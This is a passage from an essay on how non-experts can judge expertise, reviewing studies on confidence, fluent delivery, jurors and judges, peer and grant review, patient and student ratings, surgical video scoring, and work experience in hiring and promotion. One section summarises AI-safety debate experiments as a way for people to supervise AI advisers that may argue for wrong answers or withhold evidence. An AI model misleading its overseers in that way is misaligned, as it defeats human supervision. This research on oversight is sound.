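In most of these experiments, the researchers made confidence independent of knowledge, which let them measure the influence of confidence but not how often it misleads. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) let confidence arise naturally. They gave two students the same nine photographs of suspects, but each student saw a different police-style likeness of the culprit, one good and one poor. Neither could see the other's likeness. Each student earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

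The student with the good likeness was more confident and prevailed in 61% of trials, compared with 32% for the partner. In a pilot study, people who had only a poor likeness and nobody to consult picked the culprit 7% of the time. After talking to a better-informed partner, people with a poor likeness picked the culprit 60% of the time. Students with the good likeness did slightly worse after the conversation than people who had used it alone (66% against 73%). In an easier task, judging the sizes of shapes, the better-informed student prevailed 86% of the time and the partner 8%. Assertiveness and the other personality traits that Pulford and colleagues measured made no detectable difference.

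The students had no reason to bluff, because each lost money if their partner followed bad advice. Pulford and colleagues contrast this with a used-car dealer who says a car is good for another five years. Applicants for a senior post are closer to the dealer, since they gain from being chosen whether or not they are the best candidate. A board can put more trust in the confidence of a colleague who will share the consequences of the appointment.

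### A fluent lecture about nothing

The best-known experiment on a speaker's manner is the "Dr Fox" lecture, which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly described in *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973). They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on mathematics and human behaviour, and had him lecture on game theory in the education of physicians. He knew nothing about the subject, and his talk was full of contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes, but he delivered it warmly and confidently. Three audiences saw him in person or on film, totalling 55 people, mostly psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. Their answers to a questionnaire were mostly favourable.

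The study is too limited to prove that professionals can't tell nonsense from expertise, though it is often cited as proof. It had no comparison group that heard a sound lecture, and the audience were novices in game theory. The questionnaire covered such things as whether the speaker was interesting and well organised, and a person can enjoy a lecture without learning anything. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original film to students and asked them directly whether they had learned from it. These students also rated the lecturer favourably, but they did not believe they had learned much from him.

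*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence because it kept the content the same. Students watched a video of a speaker explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently. In the other she hunched over her notes and read the same script haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more than those who saw the halting one, but they did not. Fluency misled them about their own learning, which they could have tested by trying to recall the explanation, whereas a board that has just heard a fluent presentation on strategy has no similar way to test the strategy.

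### Talking more and speaking first

People who talk more in a group are more likely to become its leader. The babble hypothesis is that how much they say matters more than the quality of what they say. MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, studied 256 students who worked in 33 groups on military or business simulations and then named the members who had emerged as leaders. Speaking time predicted who was named, even after the researchers allowed for intelligence, personality and gender. They did not score the quality of the talk, so some of those who talked most may have deserved to lead, for example because they kept the group organised.

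Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?*, gave small groups of students mathematics problems to solve together. Dominant members seemed more competent to their colleagues than their ability justified, largely because they offered more suggestions. For 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone proposed.

Pulford and colleagues also found that pairs usually settled on the first answer suggested. In their experiments this generally helped, because the student with the better evidence tended to speak first. Speaking first is therefore a fair sign of knowledge if people hold back when they are unsure, but a poor one if they differ mainly in how readily they speak. A selector can't easily tell which is true in a meeting of strangers.

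### Witnesses and credentials in court

Courts regularly ask novices to choose between experts, and psychologists have used mock jurors to study how they choose. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

Jurors do not always use evidence of a witness's confidence well. In *Factoring the Role of Eyewitness Evidence in the Courtroom*, a representative US sample of 1,684 people watched videos of a mock trial. They gave the most weight to how confident the eyewitness was in court, whether or not the witness had been confident at the police lineup. A witness who was unsure at the lineup but certain at the trial has usually not seen the culprit again in between, so participants should have given the added certainty little weight. Confidence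 may work differently for expert witnesses, as *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* found that moderately confident experts seemed the most credible.

An expert's credentials matter most to jurors when they cannot follow the testimony. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which a worker blamed his illness on industrial chemicals. They varied the credentials of the worker's scientific expert and how technical the expert's language was. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was complex. Jurors who heard simple testimony relied on its content.

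Relying on credentials is sensible to a point, since a person who cannot assess an argument has to rely on something else. The experiment could not show whether the jurors were right to trust the better-qualified expert, because Cooper and colleagues assigned the credentials themselves. The result does mean that an expert with an impressive title and a weak case gains from being hard to understand. Jurors also consider experts' motives. *The "Hired Gun" Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) found that mock jurors disliked and disbelieved experts who were highly paid and testified often.

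### Whether jurors and judges notice a bad study

An expert's evidence can be weak because the research behind it is badly designed, and someone with a little scientific training might notice this without being an expert in the field. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested 248 members of the public eligible for jury service. They read about a lawsuit in which an expert described a psychological study. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws: it had no control group, its groups differed in some way besides the one being studied that could explain the result, or the person running it knew what result to expect.

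Participants rated the study without a control group lower than the sound version, but this flaw did not change how credible they found the plaintiff. The other two flaws made no measurable difference.

American judges are supposed to catch such flaws before a jury hears the evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether an expert's theory can be tested, how often the method gives wrong results, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it. Many states adopted similar rules. In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff gave Florida judges a description of an expert's study that had the same kinds of flaw. The flaws did not affect whether the judges would admit the evidence.

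Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state trial judges on how they would apply the court's criteria. Nearly all supported their role in screening evidence. But only about one in twenty clearly showed that they understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to being proved wrong, and about as few clearly understood error rates. They did much better on peer review and general acceptance, the two criteria that let a judge rely on other scientists' opinions, whereas falsifiability and error rates require some understanding of the science. Some judges may have understood more than they could explain in an interview, but their intelligence and professional skill at assessing evidence evidently did not carry over to scientific methods.

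### Hearing two advisers argue

Trials rest partly on the hope that opposing experts will expose each other's errors. AI safety researchers have tested a similar idea as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Their early experiments also provide some of the most direct evidence on whether argument helps a human novice.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges difficult questions about stories they had not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In a debate, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could reveal short quotations from it. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had been assigned the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose correctly after 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were about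 a third shorter.

Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the errors in debates to the honest debater arguing poorly, for instance by missing a useful quotation. In consultancies, 52% of the errors arose because the adviser withheld the relevant evidence. That is harder to do in a debate, because an opponent can quote whatever the other side leaves out.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions of the same kind. Human judges who followed a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the question and the two answers.

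Judges in both experiments had no prior opinion about the stories, unlike most people in a public dispute. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. Debates between AI advisers improved the accuracy of their judgments by 4% to 10% compared with a single AI adviser. Debate helped the sceptics less, although they were more often mistaken at the start. Some sceptics still moved towards the accurate answer, so they were not simply picking the adviser they already agreed with.

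### What winning an argument says about the winner

These results are better than philosophers who distrust debate might expect. But both debaters had read the same story, so the experiments tested whether it is easier to argue for a true answer than for a false one when the debaters are equally well informed. They do not show that the winner of an argument is the greater expert.

The judges could also trust that the quotations were genuine, and most of the quotations were in plain English. In Goldman's terms, the debaters turned part of an esoteric question into an exoteric one. Two economists arguing about a tax cut can't do this as easily, because a novice may not understand their sources. Goldman's indirect justification treats the ability to answer objections as a sign of knowledge. It concerns the part of a debate that a novice can't check, and the experiments provide little evidence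 about it.

Even if debates between real experts worked as well as those in the study by Michael and colleagues, a single win would be weak evidence of expertise. Suppose one adviser is right on 80% of two-answer questions and another on 60%, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the better adviser is right 73% of the time. If the true answer wins 84% of debates, whoever defends it, the better adviser will win

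$$0.73 \times 0.84 + 0.27 \times 0.16 \approx 0.65$$

or about 65% of them. Over five debates on unrelated questions, the better adviser will win the majority about 77% of the time. Both figures fall if the other adviser is the more skilful debater, and a selector who cannot judge the arguments will have trouble noticing that. A debate is therefore more useful for deciding what to do about a particular question than for deciding whom to appoint.

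## Whether peers, nearby specialists and clients judge better than strangers

A selector who cannot judge a candidate's work can ask someone closer to it. Colleagues in the same field know what good work looks like, specialists in neighbouring fields partly know, and clients have at least received the service. But colleagues are often flawed judges with gaps in their own knowledge, and they may be the candidate's friends or rivals. Clients may not understand most of what they paid for.

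### Scientists rating one another

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether life scientists know which of their colleagues will give accurate answers. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology, some with decades of experience and some with almost none. Participants briefly described their training and careers to each other, then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well they and each of the others would do on factual questions about the workshop's subject. They answered five to ten such questions, saw one another's estimates, discussed them in most cases, and answered again. The researchers already had the right answers, for example from unpublished experiments and official databases.

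The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Depending on the workshop, the average rating people received from colleagues correlated with their self-rating at 0.68 to 0.94, and with their years of experience at 0.49 to 0.84. Publications and qualifications were less consistently related to the ratings.

The ratings were a much poorer guide to accuracy. The table gives the correlation between ratings and the size of people's errors, so a negative number means that people with higher ratings tended to make smaller errors.

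| Workshop | People | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status among peers cannot identify the accurate people, but the data do not support such a firm conclusion. With 25 people, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant, and with 13 people about 0.55, so each workshop could detect only a strong relation. Nine of the twelve correlations are negative, as we would expect if peers have some idea of who knows more.

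Pooling the workshops gives a better estimate. Weighting each correlation in the first round by the number of people gives

$$\frac{21(-0.391)+24(0.215)+13(0.190)+25(-0.360)+20(-0.305)+14(-0.367)}{117}\approx -0.18$$

The second round also gives −0.18, but it adds little independent evidence because the same people answered the same questions. In both rounds the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.01. By the formula in the first section, a correlation of 0.18 means that, of two people, the one colleagues rate higher is more accurate about 56% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from about 50%, which is chance, to about 62%. Colleagues may be slightly better than this at recognising lasting knowledge, because a test of five to ten questions measures it only roughly.

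The ratings may have been weak because the raters had little information. In some workshops most participants had never met, and they rated each other after introductions that took about a minute. A stranger to the field could have given similar ratings by counting years of experience. In other workshops most participants knew each other professionally. Burgman and colleagues report that this made no difference to the results, but six small groups were unlikely to reveal a difference.

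*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study of 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, found no clear difference in accuracy by title, age or type of employer. People who had previously been asked for expert advice on the reef were no more accurate than the others. The 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not. These comparisons support the view that credentials are a poor guide to accuracy among people who already work on a subject, but they do not test what colleagues know about each other.

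### Professors who forecast an experiment

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016), a much larger study, measured several kinds of expertise separately. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes after receiving one of 18 sets of instructions. Some offered money for every hundred points, some offered a donation to charity, and others appealed to motives such as competition with other workers. Before publishing any results, the researchers showed 208 academics the average scores for three sets of instructions and asked them to forecast the other 15.

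The academics had all worked in or near behavioural economics, but neither higher rank nor more citations made their forecasts better. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the most cited academics less accurate than the least cited. Doctoral students did at least as well as the professors. Having written a paper on the motive tested in a particular version did not improve forecasts for that version, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about 5% of the average error.

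The online workers who made forecasts were complete outsiders, and their errors were more than 50% larger than the academics', mostly because they underestimated how fast everyone would press the keys. But when DellaVigna and Pope looked only at whether forecasters ranked the 15 versions correctly, undergraduates, business students and online workers did as well as the academics, with an average correlation of about 0.4 in every group. A manager who only needed to know which incentive works best could therefore have asked almost anyone.

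The academics wrongly predicted that the 15 most cited among them would be more accurate than the rest and that doctoral students would be less accurate. If asked to recommend a forecaster, they would probably have named a famous professor.

Some people forecast more accurately than others, and their accuracy on one question partly predicted this. The question concerned one of the 15 versions, which paid four cents per hundred points. Forecasters had seen the results for one cent and ten cents, and could work out a good answer from them. Academics who came 100 points closer on this question came about 10 points closer on each of the others, while online workers who did so came 31 points closer.

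These results come from one simple task, and everybody has some experience of what makes people try harder. The academics were also a select group, and differences within such a group can matter little even when the knowledge its members share matters a great deal. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) addressed the reliance on a single task by using 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the project's field did not help, and more confident people were less accurate. Some forecasters did consistently well across studies.

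However, in a tournament where teams of social scientists forecast trends such as political polarisation, teams that had published on the topic tended to be more accurate, but more confident teams did not, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Knowledge of the subject may help more in forecasting a trend over many months than in a ten-minute task. It is still uncertain when specialised knowledge improves forecasts, so a selector should not assume that it does.

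People in the same field can also share a mistake. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists consistently overestimate how well their field's interventions work. A colleague with the same bias will not notice it in a candidate, and may mark down a candidate without it.

### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

Reviewing grant applications is more like hiring. Reviewers read a detailed proposal, consider the applicant's past work, and choose a few applicants from many. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, uses committees of active scientists as reviewers. Some work on nearly the same problems as an applicant and others do not, so researchers can compare the two groups' judgments.

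A reviewer who favours applicants in her own area may be biased, or may know that they are good. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, separated these explanations using 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Li first needed to measure the quality of every proposal, including the rejected ones. Applicants for these grants have usually done much of the research already, and they publish it whether or not they get the money. Li therefore matched each proposal's title to papers the applicant published within about a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations those papers later received.

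Good scientists are also cited by more reviewers, so closeness might just reflect quality that the citation count missed. To address this, Li used the difference between committees' permanent members, who serve for four years, and their temporary members. The two groups have similar records as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times, but permanent members assess more applications and have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants should be equally good on average, but those cited by more permanent members have more influential reviewers who know their work.

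Leaving out the other factors that Li allowed for, the chance of funding is then

$$a + bR + cQ + dRQ$$

where *R* is 1 if the applicant has a close permanent reviewer and 0 otherwise, and *Q* is the proposal's quality in hundreds of citations. If close reviewers simply favour their own area, they raise the chance for good and bad proposals alike, and *b* is positive. If they know more, funding depends more on quality when they are present, and *d* is positive.

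Li found that having a close permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points regardless of quality, when the average chance was 21%. About 75 extra citations would have raised it by the same amount. Committees were also over 50% more responsive to quality when an influential member knew the applicant's work. Each extra hundred citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for applicants with a close permanent reviewer, compared with 0.67 points for those without one.

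Li then calculated what would have happened if the committees had treated these applicants like everyone else. About 2.7% of decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The final version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Excluding everyone with a connection to the candidate would thus have made these decisions slightly worse. By contrast, pension funds gained no detectable benefit from fund managers' connections. This may be because scientists have usually read the papers they cite, whereas sharing an employer or university with a manager teaches people little about the manager's investments.

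The result depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. A reviewer who recognises important work that few people cite would look biased in Li's data. Li replies that reviewers who cared about something citations don't measure would have responded less to citations in their own area, but the reviewers in the data responded more.

Even committees of specialists varied greatly in how well they judged proposals. On average, their scores were related to results, although some scientists had suspected they were not, as Li says in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). But in roughly a quarter to a third of the committees, better proposals were less likely to get funding, even after Li corrected for chance. Some of these committees may have had other aims, such as supporting new investigators.

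Lab Manager reports a study by Casadevall and colleagues in which NIH reviewers could separate the top 20% of proposals from those in the bottom half. However, their rankings within the top 20% predicted very little about which research would be cited most.

### Closer experts give lower marks

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with an American medical school that was inviting ideas for research on hormonal diseases. The school recruited 142 researchers as reviewers, about a third of whom had published on these diseases. Each scored 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10, alone and, unlike Li's reviewers, without knowing who had written them.

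Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a reviewer was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's standard medical keywords with those of the reviewer's own publications. They assigned proposals at random, so close and distant reviewers read equally good ones. They could also adjust for some reviewers marking more strictly than others, because every proposal had about 14 reviewers and nearly every reviewer scored 15 proposals.

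The closest reviewers gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the difference to specialists seeing more of what could go wrong. Anyone can understand the promise of a new treatment, but it may take a specialist to notice that the proposed measurement will not work. Favouritism towards one's own area would have raised the scores. If rivalry had lowered them, the lowest scores should have gone to proposals that were very close to the reviewer's work, or both close and original, but the researchers found neither pattern.

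This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not track which proposals succeeded, so the experiment cannot show that the stricter marks were more accurate. The evidence that close reviewers judged better is indirect. Ranking the proposals by the closest reviewers' scores moved them by an average of about 32 places. When the researchers removed some of the noise from these rankings, the specialists disagreed even more with the larger group about the best proposals, which suggests that the specialists were responding to something real.

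Li found that closeness helps an applicant, and Boudreau and colleagues found that it hurts. Unlike the reviewers in Boudreau and colleagues' study, Li's NIH reviewers saw applicants' names and discussed proposals in committee. Li also defined closeness by whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, while Boudreau and colleagues defined it by topic. Specialists may be strict about ideas in their own area but generous to people whose work they already use, which would fit both findings.

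A selector can go wrong by comparing marks from different judges. If a specialist gives one candidate 6 out of 10 and a generalist gives another 7, the two candidates may be equally good. Having the same people judge every candidate removes most of this problem, although a judge may still be closer to one candidate's field than to another's.

Reviewers may not give more weight to the opinions of people in a similar field. In *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 reviewers from seven universities could change their scores after seeing other reviewers' scores. Whether the other reviewers worked in a similar field had no measurable effect on these changes. Reviewers were more likely to lower a score after seeing criticism than to raise it after seeing praise.

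Colleagues who compete directly are harder to rely on as judges of each other. Huang, Shum and colleagues (2017), in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, studied a professional firm in China in which colleagues rated each other. Raters marked down coworkers who had already met the objective requirements for promotion. Executives have the same reason to judge each other unfairly when a board asks which of them should become chief executive.

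### What patients and students can tell

Clients have little reason to speak badly of a good doctor or teacher, and they have seen the person at work. But much of what they paid for may be esoteric in Goldman's sense. A patient knows whether the doctor listened, but usually can't tell whether the doctor should have ordered another test.

*Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care* (Chang, Hays and colleagues, 2006) compared older Americans' ratings of their care with medical records and interviews showing whether doctors had taken the recommended steps for each patient's conditions. Patients gave higher ratings when doctors communicated well, but the ratings had no detectable relation to whether doctors had taken those steps.

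Other studies give more support to patients' judgement. *A Systematic Review of Evidence on the Links between Patient Experience and Clinical Safety and Effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and found that better patient experiences usually went with safer and more effective care. Some of these studies compare whole hospitals or practices, and a well-run hospital may provide both good care and a good experience. Patients also notice some things that affect their health, such as dirty wards and unanswered calls. Their ratings may therefore help in choosing a hospital but be of little use in judging which of two polite surgeons makes better decisions.

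Student ratings of teachers can be tested more strictly, because large university courses often divide students among several teachers and give them all the same final examination. Researchers can then check whether the students of highly rated teachers learn more. A 1981 review by Peter Cohen found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and examination results. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness*, found that small studies had inflated this figure. Once they allowed for that and added newer studies, the correlation was close to zero.

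Examination results at the end of a course can be a misleading measure of teaching. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take follow-on courses. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better ratings from them, but the students of highly rated professors tended to do worse in later courses. Some professors may have taught to the examination, while others may have taught a deeper understanding that students did not appreciate at the time.

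The students were right about how well the current course was going, which they could observe. Similarly, a senior manager's clients and subordinates can say whether the manager answers questions or keeps promises, but a popular decision to postpone maintenance may cause trouble only after the manager has left. A selector will learn more by asking them what the manager did than how good the manager was.

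### Why untrained crowds could score surgery

Several studies found that laypeople can score a surgeon's technique much as other surgeons do. Chen, White and colleagues (2014), in *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills*, showed a few experienced surgeons and hundreds of online workers the same video of a robotic suturing task, and the groups' average scores were almost identical. The study used only one video, so it could not test whether a crowd would rank different surgeons correctly. But a later review, *Educational value of surgical telementoring*, reports that the scales for scoring surgical skill have proved reliable when used by untrained crowds as well as surgeons.

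Surgeons' scores of their peers' operating skill are linked to patients' complication rates. In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 Michigan surgeons each to submit a video of a weight-loss operation. Other surgeons scored the videos without knowing who was operating. Complications affected 14.5% of patients treated by the lowest-scoring quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those treated by the highest-scoring quarter. *Enhanced Training Benefits of Video Recording Surgery With Automated Hand Motion Analysis* cites a similar link for bowel surgery. These peers judged far better than those in the workshops of Burgman and colleagues, and one likely reason is that they watched the work instead of hearing a short account of a career.

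A crowd can judge surgical skill partly because much of it is visible. In keyhole surgery a camera films the instruments and the tissue, and *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill* notes that these videos capture much of what a judge of technique needs. Most people can also recognise clumsy movements because they have used their own hands all their lives.

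The scoring scales help just as much. A typical scale asks the crowd to score separate items, such as how well the two hands work together and how gently they treat the tissue, rather than whether someone is a good surgeon. It also describes what a low, middling and high score looks like. A low score for judging depth, for example, means that the instrument keeps overshooting its target. The items replace a question that only specialists can answer with several that outsiders can. Surgeons wrote them, however, so the crowd is relying on the surgeons' knowledge of which movements matter. A novice would not know what to include. Averaging many scores also cancels much of the error in individual ones.

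The surgeons' scores are an imperfect standard. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, the two experienced surgeons who rated the videos agreed only moderately, and one tended to score several points lower than the other. A crowd that disagrees with one surgeon may therefore be no less accurate than a second surgeon.

Crowds are worse at judging harder operations. *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) compares crowd and expert scores for keyhole removal of the oesophagus, a long and complex procedure. The crowd's scores agreed poorly with the experts', and the researchers suspect the operation is too difficult for laypeople to assess.

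Burgman (2015), in *What leads experts astray?*, draws a similar line between surgery and the judgments that his workshops tested. He thinks reputation and track record are useful guides when people learn a task by repetition, when results can be clearly attributed to the person who did it, and when there is a record to examine. For difficult judgments in unpredictable conditions, he says, choosing experts at random would often work as well. That is a little too pessimistic, given the pooled result from his own workshops. Surgeons also make difficult judgments, including whether to operate, and as with Levy's brake pads, a video of a skilful operation does not show that the patient needed it.

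## Past success and years of experience in choosing managers and chief executives

Few employers can watch a candidate work the way the Michigan surgeons watched one another. They usually have a CV, which lists where the candidate has worked and for how long. In an analysis of online job advertisements cited on LSE's business blog, over 80% required or preferred experience, including many for entry-level jobs.

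### Experience before hiring

In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) examined whether prior work experience is a good basis for choosing people. They went through more than 1,500 studies and pooled 81 samples that compared people's experience before joining an employer with what happened afterwards.

| Outcome | Correlation with experience before hiring | Samples | People |
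|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.06 | 44 | 11,785 |
| Performance in training | 0.11 | 21 | 8,176 |
| Leaving the employer | 0.00 | 32 | 11,676 |

As the first section showed, a validity of 0.06 means picking the better of two candidates about 52% of the time. Counting only experience of the same tasks, job or occupation hardly helps, as its validity was 0.07. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found two partial exceptions, both in small groups of studies. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job, and experience of particular tasks predicted how well people did in training.

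Older studies found a moderate link between experience and performance, but they mostly measured time in the current job. The link may arise because staff improve as they learn how their own organisation works, and because those who do badly leave. Neither effect helps an employer compare applicants from elsewhere.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give a similar figure, putting the validity of years of experience at 0.07. A widely cited 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter had put it at 0.18. Sackett and colleagues reworked existing meta-analyses rather than collecting new studies, so this may not be independent confirmation. They also estimate that the validity varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.11. If the variation follows a bell curve, the validity lies between about −0.07 and 0.21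 in four settings out of five. Even at 0.21, the more experienced of two candidates is the better one only 57% of the time.

### Why the measured validity may be too low

Researchers can measure job performance only for people who got the job. If an employer rejects everyone with less than five years' experience, the people hired differ less in experience than the applicants did, and the correlation between experience and performance is smaller among them. This is called range restriction. If experience varies twice as much among applicants as among the people hired, an uncorrected correlation of 0.06 would correspond to about 0.12 among applicants, which would raise the estimate of the employer's success rate from 52% to 54%.

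Corrections for range restriction can also be too large. Sackett and colleagues point out that about 80% of the studies in such meta-analyses tested people already in the job. Employers had seldom chosen these people by the measure under study, so its range was probably not much restricted. Earlier researchers still applied large corrections from studies of applicants to these studies of employees, and so overestimated the validity of many selection methods.

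Employers also make exceptions for talented people who lack experience, which can hide a benefit of experience. Suppose an employer hires anyone who has either long experience or outstanding talent. Everyone it hires without long experience is then outstanding, but many of the experienced people are not. The experienced staff may perform no better than the others, even if experience has improved each of them.

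Years of experience are also a crude measure. On the LSE blog, Van Iddekinge and his co-authors suggest that the link may be weak because most measures ignore the quality of the experience. Having held a job does not show that someone did it well, unless poor performers tend to lose it, and jobs with the same title can differ greatly between organisations.

Finally, people may learn most of a job early. In a 1988 meta-analysis of more than 16,000 workers, Michael McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter found that experience was most closely related to performance in groups with little experience on average. Suppose a new worker improves by ten points in the first year, and each year after that by half as much as the year before. After two years the worker is five points below the most they will ever reach, and after ten years only a fiftieth of a point below it. An employer would be right to prefer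 two years' experience to none, but would gain almost nothing by preferring twenty years to ten. Boards usually face the second choice, because nearly all candidates for senior posts have long careers.

### Doctors' years in practice

Researchers can also test the value of experience in medicine, by comparing what doctors do with what the evidence supports. In 2005 Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 studies that related the quality of care to doctors' age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in 13 more they did worse on some. Only two studies found that performance on any measure improved with experience without later declining.

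This does not mean that treating patients makes doctors worse. Many of the studies measured knowledge or use of current guidelines, and a doctor who qualified thirty years ago learned different ones. The studies also compared older and younger doctors at a single point in time, so they could not easily separate the effect of experience from that of when a doctor trained.

Patient deaths are a more direct measure. Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) studied older Americans treated in hospital by general physicians. These doctors typically take whoever arrives during their shift, so older doctors probably did not have sicker patients. Among patients treated by doctors under 40, 10.8% died within 30 days of admission, compared with 12.1% of those treated by doctors aged 60 or over. Age made no clear difference among doctors who treated many patients. Tsugawa's group later found slightly lower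 death rates among the patients of older surgeons.

Frequent practice may explain why surgeons and busy physicians did not show the decline. A patient choosing between two qualified doctors would therefore do better to ask how many cases like theirs each has treated recently than how long each has been a doctor.

### Promoting the best salespeople

A track record should be more informative than years of experience. Sales records are unusually useful because a firm knows what each person sold every month and can compare colleagues in the same market conditions. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) used such records in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* to test whether good salespeople become good managers. The Peter Principle, from a 1969 satirical book, is the idea that organisations promote people for doing their present job well until they reach one they cannot do.

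The data came from a company that sells software for tracking sales. They covered 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, and 1,553 of those workers became managers. Someone who sold twice as much as a colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. Being the top seller on a team nearly tripled the chance of promotion.

To measure how good the new managers were, Benson and colleagues followed salespeople who had worked under more than one manager. They divided each person's monthly sales into parts:

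$$\log(\text{sales}) = \text{worker} + \text{manager} + \text{firm and month} + \text{time in the job} + \text{error}$$

The worker's part is what that worker tends to sell under any manager. The manager's part is positive if people sell more under that manager than under others. A manager therefore gets no credit for inheriting a strong team.

Managers who had been better at selling had a worse effect on their teams. If one manager had sold twice as much as another, the first manager's subordinates each sold about 6% less than the second's.

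This could happen even if firms promoted the right people. A firm may promote a weak seller only if they show exceptional promise as a manager, just as an employer may hire an inexperienced person only if they are outstandingly talented. The weak sellers it passed over might have been terrible managers. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline cases, people who became managers because their firm happened to be promoting many workers that month. If a firm cares only about managerial promise, borderline candidates should make equally good managers, however much they had sold. But those from the bottom third of sellers made better managers than those from the top third, so firms had applied a lower standard to top sellers.

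The size of this difference is doubtful, because the estimates imply that subordinates sold about three times as much under the borderline managers from the bottom third, and the estimate for this group is very imprecise. The direction is better supported, since the difference between the three groups of sellers is unlikely to be due to chance.

Luck running out cannot explain the fall either. Some top sellers were lucky, so their results should drop towards the average after promotion, but this would still leave them at least as good as other managers. Benson and colleagues also found the same pattern among managers who took over a team they had never worked in, and no sign that former top sellers made up for the fall by keeping better staff.

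The firms could also have considered teamwork. Salespeople who had shared more of their sales with colleagues tended to become better managers, but they were less likely to be promoted than others with the same sales. The evidence that they made better managers is weaker, because their advantage was no longer statistically significant among borderline cases. The researchers also used sales, teamwork and time in the job to predict how well each salesperson would manage. By these predictions, promoting the best prospect on each team would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%, and even promoting a passed-over team member at random would have done slightly better than the firms' actual choices.

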